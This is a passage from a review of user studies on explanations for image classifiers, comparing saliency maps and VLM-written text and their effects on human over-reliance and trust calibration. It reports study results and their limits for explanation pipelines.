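Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of map in an experiment with 166 people, most of them technology graduates. Grad-CAM produces soft coloured areas, LIME cuts out patches, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. Each participant used one kind of map. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three photos with maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy for that class, and predicted which of six more photos it would label correctly.

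| Map | Average error in estimating accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

The Grad-CAM group did significantly better than the LIME group on both tasks, and better than the Guided Backpropagation group at estimating accuracy. But trust and satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so ratings alone would not have shown the difference in performance.

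Even the best result is not very good. After the instructions and two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but they then got more than a third of their predictions wrong. The classifier, ResNet-50, is right on roughly three quarters of ImageNet photos. If the photos in the test were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have made fewer mistakes. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

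It also gives a reason to be careful with insertion and deletion scores. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of seven computed measures, including deletion, but didn't produce the best predictions. In the LIME group, higher insertion scores were associated with worse estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Lower deletion scores were associated with better estimates for LIME and Guided Backpropagation, but the association wasn't significant for Grad-CAM.

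#### Changing only the faithfulness of the map

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because the maps differ in appearance as well as faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. Their 200 participants looked at line charts with a highlighted section and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The class depended on one section of the line, which had an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B, but the rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size.

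Each participant had 20 practice charts with feedback and then 20 test charts without it. In the best condition, the highlighting covered exactly the right section. In the others, the researchers moved it sideways so that only part of it overlapped that section. The maps otherwise looked the same.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
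| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so maps that were 70% correct were already nearly useless. The drop from 100% to 85% could have been chance.

A perfect map wasn't enough for many people either. Only 23 of the 51 people in the best condition got at least 80% of the test charts right, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. The highlighting showed where to look, but people still had to work out that the direction of the bump mattered. Similarly, if a map highlights a bird's head, people still have to work out what about the head matters.

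People's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the least accurate maps, 37% still agreed, although people shown those maps predicted hardly better than chance. Perceived understanding was related to prediction accuracy only when the maps were fully correct.

The researchers chose line charts so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. With photos, the effect could be smaller, because people may notice that a highlight misses the bird and correct for it. Every group had a map, so the experiment also can't show whether the poor maps misled people or merely failed to help.

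### Can neat outlines make a map look too certain?

A segment gets a single SHAP score, which a program usually draws as a solid colour with a sharp edge. The edge comes from SAM or from the brightness of the photo, not from the classifier, but it can suggest that the classifier used exactly that object. The drawing also doesn't show any error in the estimate. Two segments with scores of 0.40 and 0.38 might swap ranks if KernelSHAP sampled different combinations, but their outlines would look equally sharp.

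People seem to like maps that follow the shapes in a photo. In pilot tests by Alqaraawi and colleagues, most participants preferred maps that followed an object's contours over LIME's patches. The preferences for MorphoSHAP and Explain Any Concept fit this pattern.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods for highlighting image regions produce maps that depend on neither the classifier nor the data it learned from. The paper compares these methods to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a photo without using a classifier. Such a map can look convincing just because it traces the object.

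However, people can like a map without being too sure of it. Kares and colleagues found about the same trust in soft Grad-CAM areas, LIME patches and fine edges, which is some evidence against the worry about overconfidence. But LIME's patches often don't match whole objects, and the study was too small to rule out a difference of about a third of a point on the five-point trust scale. Bilgiç and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy rose together, so a clearer map can also make people more confident for good reason.

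None of these studies changed only the outline. To test its effect, researchers could show two groups the same scores, with sharp edges for one and blurred edges for the other, then compare how well each group predicts and how sure its members are. A pipeline can already reduce the risk by running the SHAP estimate several times and printing the range of scores next to each segment.

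## Does adding text help people judge when to trust the classifier?

Someone who uses a classifier has to decide whether to accept each label. Their trust is well placed if they accept the right labels and reject the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong label is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

Counting correct decisions isn't enough to compare explanations. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photos and gets 70 right. Anna accepts 60 of the right labels and 10 of the wrong ones, while Ben accepts 68 of the right labels and 18 of the wrong ones. Both make 80 correct decisions, but Ben accepts almost twice as many wrong labels.

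Ratings of trust, confidence or satisfaction are even less informative, because an explanation can raise them by making people trust every label more, which helps with the 70 right labels but does harm with the 30 wrong ones. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment on skin-lesion images with a better measure, which compares people's trust in each of 15 predictions with how well the AI performed. Participants earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions, so they gain nothing by being more or less trusting overall.

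### Text, maps or both for chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text with saliency maps in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, a text explanation, or both.

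The advice was a single finding, such as "pneumonia", and was right 70% of the time. Participants were also given some background on the patient, and rated the finding "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present". The researchers told them that each experimental condition used a different AI, although the same classifier produced all the advice. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

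Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, people with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people with both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than people with the map alone.

Text made people more likely to accept the classifier's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They agreed with the advice 67.3% of the time when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Because only 30% of the advice was wrong, a gain in accuracy of about 3 points on the right advice would cancel out a loss of 7 points on the wrong advice.

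#### Accurate explanations of wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists decided whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gave four combinations:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated higher** | Convincing | Misleading |
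| **Explanation rated lower** | Confusing | Revealing |

An explanation can be correct even when the AI's advice is wrong. For example, a text can accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung that would be relevant to pneumonia when the patient doesn't have pneumonia. In these "misleading" cases, people who saw only a text explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation.

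Explanations helped most in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Participants' estimated accuracy in these cases was:

| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text and map | 83.6% |
| Map | 79.1% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Text | 76.5% |

Having both beat having no explanation by 6.3 points, while text alone made no real difference. Some of the study's other results lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of having both remained.

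However, a doctor with a new X-ray can't know whether the explanation matches the advice without knowing whether the advice is right. In the mismatched cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the map and by 3.9 points with both, although the drop with both could have been chance (p = 0.06). A hospital therefore can't gain 6.3 points just by showing text and maps together, because it would also need explanations that reliably look worse when the classifier is wrong.

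Maps may be better at revealing errors because people can easily notice when a map highlights an irrelevant part of the lung. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. This didn't happen with text, alone or combined with a map.

#### What the participants preferred

After the 80 cases, the participants ranked the four supposed AIs:

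| Condition | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40.0% | 43.1 seconds |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% | 36.0 seconds |
| Map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 39.6 seconds |

On average, participants ranked text best and the map worst, even though people with the map did better when the advice was wrong. They also thought the AI with the map was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. People's preferences also didn't match their performance in the studies of maps alone, but in this study the preferred explanation led people to accept more wrong diagnoses.

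The radiologists generally gave the maps higher ratings for correctness, so greater correctness doesn't explain the text's advantage. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may trust text too much because it sounds assertive or human.

#### How far the results carry over

These explanations differed from those of a pipeline like VALE. The maps came from Grad-CAM, not SHAP, and there was no segmentation. The text came from a decoder trained on radiology reports, which used the classifier's predicted label and the same internal features as the classifier. VALE's VLM has no access to its classifier's internal features.

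The over-reliance will probably carry over to explanations from a separate VLM, because it seems to require only fluent text that supports the label, which VLMs are good at producing. The benefit of combining text with a map is less likely to carry over, because it depended on explanations that got worse when the advice was wrong. In the X-ray study, explanations of wrong advice usually contained much less correct information, perhaps partly because the classifier and the text decoder shared features. A separate VLM can describe a photo accurately even when the classifier is wrong. For example, if the classifier labels a heron "egret", a text about the bird's long neck and thin legs is true but makes the wrong label more believable.

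The participants also knew how to read X-rays, so they could partly check the advice. People with less knowledge may rely on the text more. The study took only about an hour, so it doesn't show whether people become more careful after a text has misled them a few times.

### What happens when the text is wrong?

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to each name the bird species in 12 photos, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was right on six of the photos. For some participants, the explanation was text from a version of Hendricks and colleagues' sentence-writing system. Others saw three photos of birds that were most similar according to the AI's features.

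Half the explanations were wrong. An explanation counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI had named, even if that was the wrong species. One of the wrong explanations described a cerulean warbler with a grey head, which that species doesn't have.

The researchers used a short test to divide the participants into experts and non-experts. With text, the experts' accuracy rose from about 48% to 57%, above the AI's 50%. The non-experts' accuracy rose from about 6% to 46%, still below the 50% they could have reached by copying the AI every time. They apparently copied most of its answers, including the wrong ones.

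The non-experts got 48.8% right when the text was correct and 42.9% when it was wrong. This group had 28 people, and the difference is only 10 answers out of 168, so it is weak evidence that wrong text does harm. The study also had no condition with the AI's answer but no explanation, so we can't tell whether the text was better than no explanation.

A good explanation should help people keep a correct answer when the AI disagrees. Experts did this more often than non-experts, but whether the text was correct made no significant difference. The similar photos had a clearer effect and, as with the X-rays, explanations that fitted a wrong answer misled people most. When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own correct answer 57% of the time if the photos didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% if all three photos showed the species the AI had named.

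Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some included words like "definitely" and "clearly", others used "might be" or "appears to be", and the rest were neutral. Tone had no significant effect on when people followed the AI, so a developer can't count on more cautious wording from the VLM to prevent over-reliance. Many participants said they would like the tone to depend on the AI's confidence. That could still be worth trying, because the tone in this study was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

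Wrong text may also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles with an AI that explained its answers in text. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate both while they used the AI and when they later worked without it. This supports the Merlin user's worry about people who are trying to learn. But Baer and colleagues point out that such studies measure how well people do the task, not how well they understand the model.

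### Can a program warn people about bad explanations?

Text probably has the most influence on people who can't see the picture, such as blind people who ask a VLM about a photo. *Believing without Seeing* tested this by giving people a question about a photo, LLaVA's answer and its explanation, but not the photo. Half the answers were correct. People had to judge whether each answer was correct or say they were unsure.

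In one experiment, people judged whether each answer was right before and after reading an explanation. In the seven groups that judged answers to questions about everyday photos, the explanations made people much more willing to decide, but hardly more accurate. They were unsure about 71% of the answers before reading the explanations and 24% afterwards. When they did decide, they were right an average of 59% of the time before and 60% afterwards. For every 100 answers, correct judgments therefore rose from about 17 to 46, and wrong ones from about 12 to 30.

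#### How the scores work

The researchers tried to solve this by showing people how good each explanation was. They computed two scores.

The first is visual fidelity, which measures how well the explanation fits the photo. A language model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person in the photo is wearing a helmet. A VLM then answers them from the photo. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so an explanation with three correct details out of four gets 0.75. Three experts checked a sample and judged about 95% of the questions suitable and about 95% of the VLM's answers correct.

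The other score is contrastiveness, which measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A language model then estimates the probability that what remains supports each answer:

contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) / sum of P for all possible answers

In one example, a VLM wrongly answered "Noon" and cited a clock, the lighting and the shadows. The probability was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon (the right answer), and close to 0 for morning and dawn, so the contrastiveness score was about 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. The visual fidelity score was 0.50 because some of the details didn't match the photo. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning about the explanation, even though it sounds careful.

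#### What the scores did for people

In the main experiment, 30 people in each condition judged answers to questions about everyday photos. The accuracy figures leave out the answers that people were unsure about:

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
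| Visual fidelity score | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Details that passed or failed the check | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| The two scores multiplied together | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4 points. But a random score reduced belief in wrong answers by 10 points, so a large part of the 15.4-point reduction may come from showing people any number. The random score also made people more suspicious of right answers, and their accuracy barely changed. The best evidence for the combined score is that people believed fewer wrong answers and also rejected fewer right ones.

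For visual fidelity, listing a few details that had passed or failed the check worked much better than showing the score. A list gives people a reason to doubt a specific part of the explanation. Renaming the score made little difference to how people responded.

Even with the combined score, people believed 45% of the wrong answers.

#### Using the scores with an image classifier

A pipeline like VALE could use visual fidelity without changes, because the check needs only the text and the photo. It might well catch an invented detail such as the portholes on the sonar ship, if the checking VLM didn't make the same mistake. But like any check against the photo alone, it can't show whether the text gives the classifier's reasons. It would also give a high score to an accurate description of a heron under the label "egret".

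Contrastiveness could help with that case. The possible answers would be the classifier's top few labels, such as egret, crane, heron and flamingo. A text that mentions only a long neck and thin legs fits all four, so its contrastiveness score would be low. But if the prompt contains the label "egret", the VLM may add features typical of egrets that aren't in the photo. The text would then score high on contrastiveness, and only the visual fidelity score could reveal the problem.

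Leaving the label out of the prompt would avoid this, but the VLM would then be giving a second opinion on the photo rather than explaining the classifier. A second opinion can help someone decide whether to accept a label, but a developer could get one more simply by asking the VLM which of the four birds is in the photo.

The classifier's own probability is another simple alternative. *Believing without Seeing* compared the combined score with LLaVA's confidence, which is based on the probability it gives to the first word or word fragment of its answer. On everyday photos, the combined score averaged 0.32 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while confidence averaged 0.25 higher. But confidence was much closer to the actual share of right answers, with an average error of 0.05 against 0.16 for the combined score. On harder, exam-style questions, the combined score was closer,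 with an average error of 0.14 against 0.36 for confidence.

The user study never showed people the classifier's confidence, so it didn't test whether scores for the text would be more useful than a plain "82% egret".

The benefit would probably also be smaller for people who can see the photo. A bird-watcher can check for a white head without help. The scores might be more useful for X-rays or sonar images, which many people can't interpret, but VLMs may be less reliable at checking those images.

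### Studies of similar pipelines

No one appears to have published a user study of a pipeline that combines SHAP, segmentation and a VLM. Several recent studies test parts of such a pipeline, but most measure participants' opinions.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, come closest to testing an outlined region with text. They asked 33 physicians and medical students to rate explanations of AI diagnoses from X-rays. The explanations included heatmaps, boxes around the relevant area, written reports, chatbot conversations and combinations of these. Some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

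| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.88 |

The box with a report got the highest ratings. It scored one point higher for practical use than a heatmap with a report, so people's opinion of a text seems to depend a lot on the picture shown with it. This is encouraging for pipelines that outline an object.

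Despite the high ratings, participants often made poor decisions. Half the AI diagnoses in the survey were wrong, and across all the methods, participants trusted half of the wrong ones. With the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The survey can't show which method led to the best decisions, because it used only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each method, and one method may have had harder X-rays.

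In one of the survey's examples, the AI diagnoses atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The report below the diagnosis doesn't mention atelectasis and instead describes a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. The text could help here because a careful reader would notice that it doesn't support the diagnosis. A VLM given the diagnosis in its prompt would be less likely to contradict it, so the reader might lose this warning.

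*LLEXICORP* (2025) also found that the picture matters. It explains image classifiers to ordinary users by describing visual patterns and highlighting where they appear. Participants agreed that the highlighted areas were right in only 61% of responses. When they accepted both the pattern and the highlighted area, they rated the explanation useful 89% of the time. The final written summaries added little. These results are also ratings, so they don't show whether anyone got better at rejecting wrong labels.

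In *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists filled in questionnaires about six reports on a skin-cancer classifier. They thought the reports could increase doctors' trust. The extra trust would help only if it went to correct diagnoses, and the questionnaires didn't test that.

The study closest to a SHAP pipeline with a VLM is Zhang and colleagues' work on conversational explanations. It used a VLM to write the answers, instead of the human expert who typed them in the earlier chat experiment. The researchers had LLaVA-1.5 generate thousands of practice conversations about four kinds of map, including SHAP. A second model removed answers it judged false, and the researchers trained LLaVA on the rest. They repeated this five times.

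Sixty people who weren't AI experts took part, in three groups of 20. One group asked the trained VLM questions about a map, another asked the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, and a control group read about the explanations. The group that used the trained VLM improved most in understanding the maps and in choosing the best of several classifiers from the maps alone. They also trusted the explanations more.

This is good evidence that a VLM can help people read attribution maps, if it has learned how the maps work. The control group makes it more convincing than a survey, although each group had only 20 people. Choosing the best classifier is also a way of trusting the right model.

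But the task is quite different from deciding whether to accept one label for one photo. Unlike the VLM in VALE, this one also explained the map rather than the bird. Its prompt included background on the classifier and the explanation method, and people could ask about anything they didn't understand.
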